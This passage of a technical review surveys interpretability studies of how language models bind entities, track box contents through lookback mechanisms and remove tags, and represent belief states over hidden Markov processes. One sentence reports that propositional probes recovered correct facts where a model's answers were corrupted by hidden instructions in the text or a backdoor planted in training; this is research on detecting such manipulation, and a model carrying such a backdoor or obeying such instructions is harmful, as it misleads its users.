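Even without any operations, the model has to connect "lamp" with Box 1 and not with Box 0. Researchers call this *binding*. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, build on an earlier finding that the vectors at such words have two parts. For the text "Alice lives in Laos. Bob lives in Peru.", the vectors are roughly

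$$h_{\text{Alice}} \approx f(\text{Alice}) + b_1, \quad h_{\text{Laos}} \approx f(\text{Laos}) + b'_1, \quad h_{\text{Bob}} \approx f(\text{Bob}) + b_2, \quad h_{\text{Peru}} \approx f(\text{Peru}) + b'_2.$$

The $f$ part represents the word, and the $b$ part indicates which pair it belongs to. Within a small *binding subspace* of the activations, $b_1$ is more similar to $b'_1$ than to $b'_2$, so the model can match Alice with Laos.

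The binding part largely reflects order. In the box example, the lamp is the second object and Box 1 is the second box, regardless of their names. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) found in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* that a model can use two such positions at once. In one of their stories, Sean and Jose each have a birthplace and a current home. At layer 15 of Llama3-8B-Instruct, two directions were enough to separate the cities into a grid by person and relation. Berlin, Jose's current home, belongs in the cell for the second person and second relation.

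To test whether the model uses this grid, Dai and colleagues moved the vector of a city such as Berlin around the plane and then asked the model for that city. The city's logit was highest when the vector was in the city's own cell and fell smoothly as the vector moved away. Disturbing the vectors along the plane's directions lowered the model's accuracy, while disturbing them along random directions had little or no effect.

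*Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) also describes two ways a model can retrieve an object besides using order. The *lexical* mechanism looks for the group that contains the queried name. The *reflexive* mechanism uses a direct pointer to the answer word and fails if that word is not in the text. According to Tang and colleagues, the same work found that binding by position is strongest near the beginning and end of a text, so the other two mechanisms could help a model that has to separate many groups.

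### How a lookback retrieves an answer

In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced how Llama-3-70B-Instruct gets from a story to an answer about what a character believes. In one story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The right answer is "coffee" if the model is asked what Carla believes the cup contains, and "unknown" if it is asked what Bob believes. The model answered about 95 percent of such questions correctly.

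In a *lookback*, the model fetches information that it stored at an earlier token. The earlier token holds an *address*, which is a label, and a *payload*, which is the stored information. A later token holds a *pointer*, which is another copy of the label. Attention turns the pointer into a query and the address into a key. When the query and key match, attention copies the payload to the later token.

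For the question about Carla, the process has five steps:

1. The model gives each character, container and drink a number for its order of appearance. Bob, the bottle and the beer are first of their kind, and Carla, the cup and the coffee are second.
2. It copies the numbers of the character and the container to the drink. The vector at "coffee" now holds the address "second character, second container" and the payload "second drink".
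3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model copies their numbers to the final token, where they form a pointer.
4. In the *binding lookback*, this pointer matches the address at "coffee", and attention fetches the payload "second drink".
5. In the *answer lookback*, "second drink" becomes a pointer itself. It matches the number stored at "coffee", and attention fetches the word.

If the fourth step is right, the final token should hold the drink's position before it holds the drink's name. Prakash and colleagues tested this by activation patching, using a second story that introduced Carla and the cup first and had new drinks. The question was the same, but the correct answer was now "tea", the first drink in that story. They copied the final token's vector from the second story into the original, one layer at a time.

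Copying the vector after layer 56 made the model answer "tea" in all 80 test cases. Copying it between layers 34 and 52 made the model answer "beer", the first drink in the original story. Beer is the wrong answer in that story and does not appear in the second story, so the vector must have carried the information "first drink" and not the word "tea".

In a second test, Prakash and colleagues looked for the addresses by reversing the order of the two story sentences, which changes every number but not the words. They took the vectors at "beer" and "coffee" from the reversed story and put them at the same words in the original. In layers 33 to 38, this switched the answer from coffee to beer, because "beer" now had the address for the second character and container.

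They also replaced the vectors at the characters and containers. In layers 20 to 34 this switched the answer too, but only if they held the vectors at the drinks fixed. Otherwise, the model copied the new numbers to both the address and the pointer, so the two still matched and the answer stayed the same. Patching without holding the drink vectors fixed would therefore have missed numbers the model uses.

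### When one character sees another

Some stories add that Bob can observe Carla's actions, so Bob should know about the coffee. In these stories, Prakash and colleagues found evidence of a third lookback. The model appears to create a label for the sentence about who can see whom, and later tokens use this label to fetch information about the observed character.

They took vectors from a story in which the character could see and patched them into a story in which the character could not. Patching the visibility sentence changed the answer in layers 10 to 23, and patching the question and answer tokens changed it after layer 31. In the layers between these ranges, the answer changed only when they patched both places together. A lookback would produce this result, since changing only the address or only the pointer would leave the two without a match. The payload seems to be the observed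 character's number, but stories with two characters are not enough to confirm this.

Prakash and colleagues found similar results in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, and in the parts of the analysis they could repeat on BigToM, an existing set of belief questions. However, the pointer to the answer occupied different subspaces in the two datasets, so an edit fitted to one may not work on the other. In stories with three characters, the models could still answer when no character could see another, but none of the three models did so consistently when some characters could see others.

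These experiments show that the model links some of the people and objects in a story before it reads the question. The vector at "coffee" already links the drink to Carla and the cup, and it cannot depend on a question that comes later. But nobody empties or refills a container in these stories, so the experiments don't show what a model does when a later sentence makes an earlier link out of date.

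### Looking for a record of every box

Tang and colleagues studied such changes in CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B. They first tested whether the models build a record of all the boxes while reading.

The researchers trained linear probes on the vector at the final word, "the". For each of 100 possible objects, a *global* probe predicted which of the seven boxes held it, or that none did. A *local* probe predicted only whether the object was in the queried box. For objects mentioned in the story, the global probes stayed below 30 percent accuracy in CodeLlama-13B (chance was about 12 percent), while the local probes reached nearly 90 percent. Another set of probes accurately identified which objects were mentioned in the story, so the vector contained information about the rest of the story, but that information was not organized by box.

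The 90 percent figure sounds better than it is. If a story mentions nine objects and one of them is in the queried box, a probe that always answers "absent" is right for eight of the nine, or 89 percent. *Recall* and *precision* are more informative here. Recall is the share of objects in the box that the probe finds, and precision is the share of the probe's "present" answers that are correct. Tang and colleagues reported both for probes of a single box's contents:

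| Model | Token the probe reads | Accuracy | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B | box number in an operation | 88% | 29% | 13% |
| CodeLlama-13B | box number in the question | 77% | 36% | 9% |
| CodeLlama-13B | final "the" | 89% | 63% | 57% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | box number in an operation | 85% | 51% | 15% |

Accuracy is nearly the same in the first and third rows, but precision rises from 13 to 57 percent. In CodeLlama-13B, the contents of a box are therefore much easier to read at the end of the question than right after an operation on that box.

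The model could still process the operations one by one after the question arrives, using a layer or two for each. In the three-box example, Box 1 first holds the lamp, then the lamp and the ring, and finally all three objects. A model that worked through these states in order should represent the earlier ones in earlier layers. Tang and colleagues trained probes for each state, using stories for which the model had answered correctly. The earlier states were readable around the same layers as the final state, with no peak in earlier layers, but less accurately. This is what one would expect if the probes were only picking up the objects that the states share.

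Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers the relevant facts in parallel once it knows which box the question is about. Their results are good evidence that the model does not apply one operation per layer at the final token. They are weaker evidence against the scan that transformers trained on permutations learn, because the early layers of a scan hold the combined effect of several operations rather than an earlier state of the box.

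### Adding an object

To see how the model gathers these facts, Tang and colleagues traced the effect of PUT operations with *path patching*, a form of activation patching that follows the influence of one component on particular later ones. They found four groups of attention heads. The groups have letters that run backwards from the answer, so the information passes from D to A:

| Group | Where it works | What it does |
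|---|---|---|
| D | the box number in the earlier sentence, early layers | attends to that sentence and records the object's position in the order |
| C | the box number in the question, middle layers | attends to the earlier mention of the same box and fetches the position |
| B | the final token, middle layers | attends to the box number in the question and fetches the position from there |
| A | the final token, later layers | attends to the object at that position and raises its logit |

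For "Put the ring into Box 1", group D records the ring's position at the token "1". When the question repeats "Box 1", groups C and B pass that position to the final token, and group A uses it to find the word "ring". The last step is an answer lookback like the one in the belief stories.

The model handles objects from the initial description in the same way, though partly with different heads. CodeLlama-13B used 106 heads for described objects and 118 for added ones. The two sets overlapped considerably in groups A and B but very little in C and D. But the D heads from one set could largely replace those from the other, so they seem to do the same job for different kinds of sentence.

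A patching test confirmed that the middle layers pass on positions. In the original story, the description put an apple in Box 1 and jade in Box 2, and later sentences added a map to Box 3 and a photo to Box 1, so the right answer for Box 1 was the apple and the photo. In a second story with other objects, the contents of Box 1 came second in the description and first among the additions. Copying the final token's vector from the second story into the original pushed the model towards jade and the map, which hold those two positions in the original. The directions that carried the position of a described object worked just as well for an added one.

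A PUT operation therefore seems to add a second entry to the text's record rather than rewrite a stored list of what is in Box 1, so the model has to retrieve both entries when the question comes. In tests with one PUT operation, CodeLlama-13B usually listed either the original objects or the added ones, not both. The first object it named was correct in 91 percent of cases, but the full list was correct in only 19 percent of them. The four groups explain how the model finds an object, but they don't explain how it completes a list.

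### Removing an object

Retrieval alone cannot handle a removal. After "Remove the coin from Box 2", the cache still contains the entry that links the coin to Box 2, so something has to keep the model from using it.

Tang and colleagues measured how objects' logits changed when a sentence removing one of the objects was added to the text. Most objects' logits rose, but the removed object's rose much less, so it fell in the ranking. It also fell when the question was about a different box from the one it was removed from, which suggests that the model suppresses the object everywhere.

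Tang and colleagues then looked for the signal that stops the model from naming a removed object. For each combination of object and box, a probe classified the object as absent, present or removed. In the removal sentence, the probe could detect "removed" at both the object's name and the box number. To find out which of these the model uses, they erased the probe's directions at one token and one layer at a time. If an edit worked, the model would name the removed object again.

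Erasing the removal signal at the object's name worked in the early layers. Erasing it at the box number did not work, even across many layers, and neither did reversing it there. The model therefore stores a removal signal at the box number that it seems not to use. It instead uses a *remove tag* on the object's name, and this tag does not specify a box.

For PUT operations, by contrast, erasing the *exist tag* at the box number made the model leave out the added object while still naming the others. Tang and colleagues describe MOVE as a combination of the two operations, with a remove tag on the object and an exist tag at its new box. If the remove tag suppresses the object everywhere, the exist tag presumably has to outweigh it at the destination, but they did not test how the two tags interact.

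### Where the remove tag goes wrong

In the original box task, a tag without a box does no harm, because no two boxes contain the same kind of object. If the coin is gone from Box 2, it is gone altogether. But suppose Box 0 contains a pill and Box 3 contains a jar and another pill. The text then removes the pill from Box 0 and asks about Box 3. The mechanism would proceed as follows:

1. Binding links Box 3 to "jar" and to its own "pill".
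2. The removal sentence puts a remove tag on the word "pill", with no usable record that it applies only to Box 0.
3. The question leads the model to retrieve the jar and the pill from Box 3.
4. The tag suppresses "pill", and the model answers only "jar".

Tang and colleagues wrote 300 stories of this kind and 300 for each of two other cases where the tag should also lead to a wrong answer. In one, an object is removed from a box that never contained it. In the other, an object is removed and later put back. They counted how often the model wrongly left out the object, then erased the tag in those stories and counted how often the model included the object.

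| Case | Model | Object wrongly missing | Recovered by erasing the tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed from a box that never held it | CodeLlama-13B | 84% | 66% |
| | Llama-3.1-70B | 49% | 59% |
| Same object in two boxes | CodeLlama-13B | 56% | 73% |
| | Llama-3.1-70B | 27% | 74% |
| Removed, then put back | CodeLlama-13B | 62% | 24% |
| | Llama-3.1-70B | 1% | 50% |

The case with the same object in two boxes, such as a pill in each, is the clearest test because nothing about it is unclear. By contrast, an instruction to remove a hat from a box without a hat is impossible to follow, and a reader might assume that the writer had confused the boxes. Erasing the tag would lower the failure rate in the same-object case from 56 to about 15 percent in CodeLlama-13B, and from 27 to about 7 percent in Llama-3.1-70B.

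To put an object back, the model must recognize that the PUT came after the removal. Erasing the tag does not provide that information, which could be why it helped CodeLlama-13B so little. Llama-3.1-70B almost never made the mistake, so its 50 percent recovery rate is based on about three stories.

These recovery rates are for the best layer in each case, and the researchers knew which removals the model should disregard. Erasing the tag after a valid removal would make the model treat the removed object as still present. The edit is useful as evidence for the mechanism, but not as a way to make the model track objects correctly.

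Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B also suppressed objects in unrelated boxes, though Llama-2-7B did not, so the effect is not limited to models trained on code.

### Limits of the evidence against incremental tracking

The evidence that models do not track boxes as they read comes mostly from probes that failed to find a record of the boxes. All of these probes were linear, and those for a box's contents after each operation read only the last layer. That layer mainly predicts the next word, so a record might be easier to find in the middle layers. A separate test makes this somewhat less likely, because probes for the removals and additions in all earlier sentences, applied at a later box number, did little better than guessing.

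The models also performed poorly in the format used for the probes. When one operation affected the queried box, Llama-3.1-70B answered fully correctly 29 percent of the time. With two solved examples in the prompt, this rose to 91 percent. Tang and colleagues left out such examples when probing for box contents to save computing time, so the model may not have recognized the task. In some models, adding examples also changed how removals affected other objects. The probes would be worth repeating with solved examples in the prompt.

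The most important limit of these experiments is the task. Tang and colleagues suspect that the models have little need to track states step by step because each operation names its object. The table at the start of this section supports this explanation, since the last sentence about each object is enough to locate it. Gathering those sentences in parallel suits the task, even if the model's version of removal is faulty. It would fail on "Swap the contents of Box 1 and Box 2", which names no objects and has a result that depends on everything before it. The experiments show how models handle explicit updates, but not whether they track objects incrementally when a text requires it.

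### Reading facts out of a story

Other studies have decoded much more of a story's content, usually because nothing in the story changes. Feng and colleagues built *propositional probes*, which turn a model's activations into a list of statements such as LivesIn(Alice, Laos). Their stories describe two people, each with a name, a country, an occupation and a favourite food.

The method assembles statements from parts because training a separate probe for every possible statement would be impractical. Linear probes on layer 20 of Tulu-2-13B, a 40-layer model, detect names, countries, occupations and foods at individual tokens. The method then compares each detected attribute with each name in the binding subspace and assigns the attribute to the name that matches best. If the vector at "Laos" is closer to "Alice" than to "Bob" in that subspace, the method outputs LivesIn(Alice, Laos).

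Feng and colleagues trained the probes on simple template sentences, then tested them on short stories with the same facts and on Spanish translations. They scored the probes by the overlap between the decoded and true statements, as a share of all statements in either set. The score was within 10 percent of the one they got by prompting the model for the facts.

The decoded statements were also more accurate than the model's own answers in three settings that led it to answer wrongly: instructions hidden in the text, a backdoor planted during training, and gender stereotypes about occupations. The model had evidently encoded the right facts but not used them in its answers. However, each fact came from one place in the text and stayed true throughout. Feng and colleagues left state changes to future work.

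A readout can also miss a binding that is present in the activations. *A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the directions found by the Jacobian lens show who did what to whom. It used groups of sentences with the same people in opposite roles, such as a doctor treating a nurse and a nurse treating a doctor. In three models with 12 to 27 billion parameters, linear probes identified the roles almost perfectly from the full residual stream. The probes did worse on the part of the stream that the lens can express as words than on a random subspace of the same size.

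The best earlier evidence that language models track a changing state comes from *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, which studied BART and T5. In one of its domains, a text lists what several beakers contain and then describes changes to them. Linear probes could recover the current contents from the models' representations, so the models represented the updated state. Editing those representations changed the generated text in predictable ways, so the models also used that state.

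This is compatible with the results on the box task because BART and T5 have an encoder that reads in both directions. The beaker probes read the tokens that describe each beaker's initial contents. Those tokens can attend to the later text, so their vectors can encode the beaker's final contents. CodeLlama and Llama read only from left to right, so they can only encode changes to a box in the vectors of tokens that come after its initial description.

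## Probability distributions over hidden variables

In the box stories, an object's location is always certain. When a text gives only partial evidence about the facts, the best a model can do is hold a belief state, which assigns a probability to each possibility.

Researchers often study belief states with *hidden Markov models* (HMMs), which let them calculate the correct belief after every input. An HMM moves between a fixed set of states that an observer cannot see, and produces one visible symbol at each step. The probabilities of each symbol and each next state depend only on the current state.

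### One step of belief updating

Let $b_t(i)$ be the probability of state $i$ before the observer sees the symbol $x_t$. If $E_i(x)$ is the probability of symbol $x$ in state $i$, and $T_{ij}$ is the probability of moving from state $i$ to state $j$, the update has two parts:

$$b_t^+(i) = \frac{b_t(i)\,E_i(x_t)}{\sum_k b_t(k)\,E_k(x_t)}, \qquad b_{t+1}(j) = \sum_i b_t^+(i)\,T_{ij}.$$

The first part is Bayes' rule, which gives more weight to the states that make the symbol likely. The second part accounts for the move to the next state.

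Suppose there are two states, each with probability 0.5, and symbol 1 has probability 0.8 in the first state and 0.3 in the second. When a 1 appears, the probability of the first state becomes

$$\frac{0.5 \cdot 0.8}{0.5 \cdot 0.8 + 0.5 \cdot 0.3} = \frac{0.40}{0.55} = 0.727.$$

The process then stays in the same state with probability 0.9 and switches with probability 0.1, so the first state has probability $0.727 \cdot 0.9 + 0.273 \cdot 0.1 = 0.682$ before the next symbol.

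A second 1 would raise this to 0.781, a smaller increase than the first 1 produced. How much a symbol changes the belief depends on what the belief was before. The observer therefore computes the exact belief by multiplying matrices, one per symbol, and dividing the result by its total, rather than by adding a separate contribution from each symbol. A deep transformer could in principle multiply these matrices in pairs, as it does with shuffles, but a single attention layer cannot.

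### Beliefs as points in a triangle

A belief over two states is a point on a line segment, because one number determines it. A belief over three states is a point in a triangle. Each corner stands for certainty about one state, and the centre gives all three the same probability. In general, the possible beliefs over $K$ states form a *simplex* with $K-1$ dimensions.

In some processes, the possible beliefs form a fractal inside the simplex. The standard example is Mess3, an HMM with three states and three symbols, A, B and C. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) studies one version that stays in its current state with probability 0.7 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.15. It then produces the resulting state's own symbol with probability 0.6 and each of the other two symbols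 with probability 0.2.

Seeing an A moves every belief towards the A corner, which squeezes the triangle into a smaller, distorted one. Seeing a B or a C has the same effect at its own corner. The latest symbol therefore determines which of the three smaller triangles contains the belief, the symbol before it determines which still smaller triangle within that one, and so on. The same pattern repeats at every scale because the update repeatedly applies the same three maps.

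For other processes, an observer can hold only a few possible beliefs about the hidden state. The Zero-One-Random process cycles through a 0, a 1 and a random bit. If the first two symbols are "01", the observer knows that the random bit comes next. If they are "10", the next symbol is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. Under both beliefs, the next symbol has a 50 percent chance of being 1, but the predictions for the symbols after it differ.

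### The Mess3 experiment

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, predicted that a transformer trained only to predict the next symbol would represent these beliefs. They trained a small transformer on Mess3 and recorded its final residual stream vector $a$, which has 64 numbers, for every possible input sequence. Then they fitted a linear map to the correct beliefs,

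$$b \approx Wa + c,$$

and plotted the results in the triangle. The plot closely resembled the predicted fractal.

A map from 64 dimensions could perhaps produce a fractal from unrelated data, so Shai and colleagues ran several controls. They fitted the map on 20 percent of the data, and the fractal still appeared in the other 80 percent. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the map sent every point to the centre of the triangle. The fractal was blurred or missing in versions of the network saved earlier in training, and it emerged gradually as the network's predictions improved.

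Shai and colleagues used a second process to test whether the network represents the belief or only its next prediction. Mess3 can't distinguish the two, because similar beliefs in that process also give similar predictions. The second process produces two random bits and then a third bit that is 1 if exactly one of them was 1. It has 36 possible beliefs, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between beliefs much better ($R^2 = 0.95$) than distances between next-bit predictions ($R^2 = 0.31$).

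The researchers found this geometry only when they concatenated the vectors from all layers, because no single layer contained it. The last layer can drop differences that don't affect the next bit. A hand-built transformer solves this task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly, so the task doesn't require the linear geometry, though training tends to produce it.

### How much an untrained network provides

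The gradual appearance of the fractal is good evidence that training matters for Mess3. In other processes, a probe can score as well on an untrained network as on a trained one. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained two-layer transformers on HMMs with four states and six symbols, and varied how clearly the symbols revealed the state. The table gives the belief errors of linear probes as KL divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is 0 for a perfect match.

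| How clearly symbols reveal the state | Belief error, trained network | Belief error, untrained network | Belief error, last four symbols alone | Transition error, trained network | Transition error, untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly | 0.029 | 0.032 | 0.027 | 0.114 | 0.120 |
| Moderately | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.011 | 0.221 | 0.271 |
| Barely | 0.0029 | 0.0029 | 0.0004 | 0.360 | 0.350 |

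The trained networks' predictions were nearly optimal, but the probability distribution over hidden variables was no easier to decode from their activations than from those of untrained networks. Even random attention weights pass on recent symbols, and in these processes the last four symbols contain almost all the information a probe needs to recover that distribution.

To measure the transition error, X sorted the activations into four clusters and compared the network's moves between clusters with the HMM's true transition probabilities. Shuffling the cluster labels gave errors of 0.36 to 0.38. Training made a clear difference only in the middle case.

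X also replaced the activation at one position with the average for a chosen cluster. When the symbols revealed the state clearly, this reduced the output's error relative to the correct symbol probabilities for that state from 0.785 to 0.323. Using the wrong cluster's average raised the error to 0.938. These activations come from the last layer, which feeds directly into the output, so the test shows that the clusters correspond to different predictions, but not that the network uses a belief to compute later predictions.

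### How attention adds up the evidence

An exact observer gets each new belief from the previous one. Attention in a transformer's first layer can't do this, because it reads only the symbols' embeddings, which contain no beliefs. Piotrowski and colleagues worked out the best that such a layer could do if each symbol contributed separately. For the hidden state $S_d$ at position $d$, the result is

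$$r_d = P(S_d) + \sum_{s=1}^{d} \big[\,P(S_d \mid x_s) - P(S_d)\,\big].$$

The first term is the belief without any evidence. Each term in the sum is the correction the observer would make to that belief if $x_s$ were the only symbol seen.

Older symbols matter less because the hidden state may have changed since they appeared. If Mess3 moves to each of the other two states with probability $x$, every step multiplies a symbol's correction by $1 - 3x$. With $x = 0.15$, the factor is 0.55, and a symbol from three steps ago keeps about 17 percent of its original effect. The table compares the exact beliefs in states A, B and C with the sums from the formula.

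| Symbols so far | Exact belief | Sum of separate corrections |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 |
| A, A | 0.73, 0.13, 0.13 | 0.75, 0.13, 0.13 |
| A, B | 0.32, 0.51, 0.17 | 0.35, 0.53, 0.13 |
| a long run of A | 0.82, 0.09, 0.09 | 0.93, 0.04, 0.04 |

The sum is close for short sequences but overconfident after a long run of As, because it gives every A full weight even when the earlier ones have already made state A likely.

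Piotrowski and colleagues found this computation in one-layer transformers. The attention weights fell by a factor of about $1 - 3x$ per step and hardly depended on which symbols appeared. The vectors that attention added to the residual stream pointed towards the three corners of the triangle. After attention, the activations formed a fractal that matched the formula and differed from the fractal of exact beliefs. The feedforward network then transformed the first fractal into the second, though how it does this is less clear. The formula matched closely when each state produced its own symbol between 20 and 60 percent of the time, and gradually less closely outside that range.

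The theory also predicts when one attention head is not enough. If $x$ is above ⅓, the process usually leaves its state, so an A is evidence for state A now but against it one step later. The factor $1 - 3x$ is then negative, so a symbol's influence changes sign with every step. Attention weights can't be negative, and transformers with one head did worse on these processes. In transformers with two heads, one head handled symbols at even distances and the other handled symbols at odd distances, and they shifted the belief in opposite directions.

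These networks rebuild the belief from the symbols at every position, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku recomputes its character count. They can still be accurate. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025), a transformer with 2.68 million parameters learned to track hidden Markov models on sequences of 20 symbols, and its uncertainty stayed close to the exact value on sequences of up to 50 symbols.

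### Separate beliefs about separate things

A world usually has many hidden variables. If Mary and John can each be in any of six rooms, there are 36 combinations, and a belief over them has 35 dimensions. If what the observer sees never links the two people's locations, a separate belief for each person holds the same information and needs only 5 + 5 = 10 dimensions.

*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) tests whether transformers learn a joint belief or separate beliefs by running five three-state processes side by side. Each combination of their outputs was a single token from a vocabulary of 432, so nothing in the input showed that there were five processes. A joint belief would vary in $3^5 - 1 = 242$ dimensions, and five separate beliefs would vary in $5 \times (3 - 1) = 10$.

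The number of dimensions needed to capture 95 percent of the variation in the activations fell from about 100 before training to 11 afterward. A joint belief would have needed 135 by the same measure. The beliefs about different processes also lay in nearly perpendicular subspaces, and the embeddings already separated the five parts of each token. A wider network, with room for the full joint belief, gave similar results.

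The transformers tended to represent beliefs about the five processes separately, even when this made their predictions worse. In one experiment, Shai and colleagues replaced some tokens with random ones. An observer can't tell which tokens are random, and a random token carries no information about any of the processes, so the correct beliefs about them become linked. The networks still compressed their activations to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. When there was a lot of noise, the activations later expanded into more dimensions and the networks recovered some of the lost accuracy. Older recurrent networks showed a similar but less consistent tendency.

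### A hidden variable in natural-looking text

Nobody knows the correct beliefs for ordinary English, because nobody can write down all the hidden variables behind it. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, avoided this problem by adding a known hidden variable. The language model Gemma-2-2B wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea pushed its activations in one of eight unrelated directions at every token. The directions came from a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that breaks activations into a large set of features. The active direction was the hidden state, which stayed the same with probability 0.95 at each token and otherwise moved to one of its two neighbours on a ring.

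Gemma gives the probability of each token under all eight directions, so Jerpelea could compute the correct belief. Jerpelea then trained a new transformer with 110 million parameters on the text alone and used a linear probe to predict the correct belief from its activations. The probe reached an $R^2$ of 0.49 and identified the active direction 57.7 percent of the time, compared with 76.2 percent for an observer with full access to Gemma and 12.5 percent for guessing.

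A second transformer was trained on text in which the hidden state could jump to any of the other seven directions. Its probe reached an $R^2$ of 0.41 on the original documents, so most of the first result comes from detecting the directions' traces in recent text. The remaining difference seems to come from having learned the ring, since it disappeared when Jerpelea looked only at the part of each document before the first change of direction, where the ring doesn't help.

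The ring also shaped how the first transformer represented the eight states themselves, as distinct from its belief about which one is active. Jerpelea averaged the activations for each state, again using only text before the first change so that traces of a neighbouring state could not distort the averages. A circle in the ring's order explained 38 percent of the variation between these averages, more than any of the other 2,519 possible orders. In the control networks, the true order did not fit unusually well.

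The evidence is much weaker for models trained on real text. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a search of Gemma-2-9B for simplex-shaped groups of features, which found 13 candidates. Only a few of these allowed anything to be predicted better from position within the simplex than from the single features.

### Curved representations of a mean and a spread

Some hidden variables are continuous. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched that distribution. As the researchers varied the distribution's mean from 300 to 700, the model's activations followed a smooth curve. Varying the spread produced another curve.

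When the mean jumped from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers, the model's predicted mean soon followed. Its predicted spread grew at first and took about 300 more numbers to return to normal. An observer who believed the distribution never changes would average all the numbers, and after 300 new ones would expect a mean of only about 392. Sarfati and colleagues conclude that the model is not an ideal observer of this kind. But that observer is a poor standard here, since one who allowed for sudden changes would also adapt quickly. After several jumps back and forth, the model adapted even faster.

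Editing an activation along a straight line can distort the prediction, because the line leaves the curve. Moving an activation for mean 300 halfway to the average activation for mean 700 in a straight line produced a prediction with the intended mean of 500 but far too much spread. Moving along the curve kept the spread close to its original value. These edits show that an activation's position on the curve affects the output, but they were made at the last layer, where a large effect is expected. The curves represent the model's estimates of the mean and spread, not its uncertainty about those estimates.

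### Whether models use their beliefs

In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested pretrained language models on hidden Markov model (HMM) sequences in the prompt. Linear probes could decode the correct belief from Qwen-3-1.7B. When they patched in activations from a sequence with a different belief, the model's predictions usually changed to match.

The patches failed in the first three layers when the hidden state changed slowly and the symbols were noisy, even though probes could already decode the belief there. Later layers can still attend to the original symbols, so a belief at one early position may have little influence. In OLMo-2-1B, the belief was decodable but no patch worked. The test compares the output with the correct prediction rather than the model's own prediction, so OLMo's poor performance on the task may partly explain this failure.

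Dai and colleagues conclude that the models approximate a belief from a short window of recent symbols rather than updating it symbol by symbol. A predictor based on the last four symbols explained the effects of patching better than two alternatives, one using only the latest symbol and one updating a belief step by step. However, for the four-symbol predictor, they patched its scores for the next symbol. These are closer to the output than a belief about hidden states, which may have given this predictor an advantage.

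Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs*, studied a task in which a model recommends one of three flights in each of five rounds, then learns which one the user preferred. The hidden variable is how much the user cares about departure time, duration, stops and price. One version of Gemma-2-9B had learned from the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant, and another from the users' true choices. In the last round, the first agreed with the ideal assistant 84 percent of the time and the second 69 percent.

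Linear probes could decode beliefs about the user's preferences from both models, more accurately from the first. Tsvilodub and colleagues found no significant relationship between how accurate a model's decoded belief was in a given case and how close its choice probabilities were to the ideal ones. However, the accuracy of choice probabilities decoded from the activations strongly predicted how close the model's actual choice probabilities were to the ideal.

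This doesn't show that the models ignore their beliefs, because the quality of a belief and the quality of a choice can differ for other reasons:

- If one flight is both cheaper and shorter, users who care only about price and users who care only about duration will both choose it. A model with the wrong belief can still make the right recommendation.
- If two flights are almost equally good for this user, a model with the right belief can easily choose the wrong one after a small error in comparing them.
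- The probe measures the belief imperfectly. If the model spreads its belief over many tokens, errors in the measurement could hide a real relationship.

Even a strong correlation between the accuracy of the belief and the quality of the choice would not have shown that one causes the other, since an easy conversation could improve both.

Tsvilodub and colleagues therefore changed the beliefs directly by mixing in the average activation for a strong preference, such as a dislike of high prices, across 33 tokens and eight layers. They then checked whether the recommendation changed when the ideal assistant's would and stayed the same otherwise. The model trained on the assistant's recommendations scored 0.77, and the model trained on true choices scored 0.52, close to chance. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect. The first model's recommendations therefore depend at least in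 part on its belief. The evidence about the second model is weaker because the researchers had chosen the layers and tokens to suit the first.

Other results suggest that the second model holds useful beliefs but doesn't fully use them. When Tsvilodub and colleagues calculated the best flight from its decoded beliefs, agreement with the ideal assistant rose from 69 to 78 percent. The same calculation raised the first model's agreement only from 84 to 86 percent. Giving the second model the first one's belief vectors improved its score on the editing test from 0.52 to 0.61, still well below 0.77.

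They also looked for signs that the first model updates its belief from round to round. When they restricted its attention so that information could pass only from each round to the next, its agreement with the ideal assistant fell from 84 to 56 percent. When they made it gather the evidence from all rounds at once, without intermediate beliefs, agreement fell to 68 percent. The smaller drop suggests that the model gathers the evidence at the end, but only weakly, because both restrictions forced it to work in a way it had never met in training.

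## Architectures that keep the state apart from the prediction

An ordinary transformer computes its state and its predictions in the same vectors. At every layer, the vector at a token supplies keys and values that later tokens attend to, and it also contributes to predicting the next token. Some newer language models use separate vectors for the two. Comparing them with ordinary transformers can show whether sharing the vectors makes predictions worse, and the separate parts are easier to study. Models built for robots and games have long kept state and prediction apart because they have to predict several steps ahead without new input.

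### Two demands on one vector

In "Mary walks to the garden.", the token after "garden" is a full stop, which a model can predict from grammar alone. But the model may later be asked where the football is, so "garden" is also a good place to record that the ball has moved with her. The vector at "garden" has to serve both purposes.

Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, show that the training signal has the same two parts. Let $\ell_i$ be the error in predicting the token after position $i$, and let $\mathcal{L}$ be the average error over a text of $T$ tokens. The model uses the same parameters at every position, so $\nabla_{\theta_i}$ stands for the gradient through their use at position $i$ only. Later tokens cannot affect earlier ones, so this use influences $\ell_i$ and the errors after it, but none before it:

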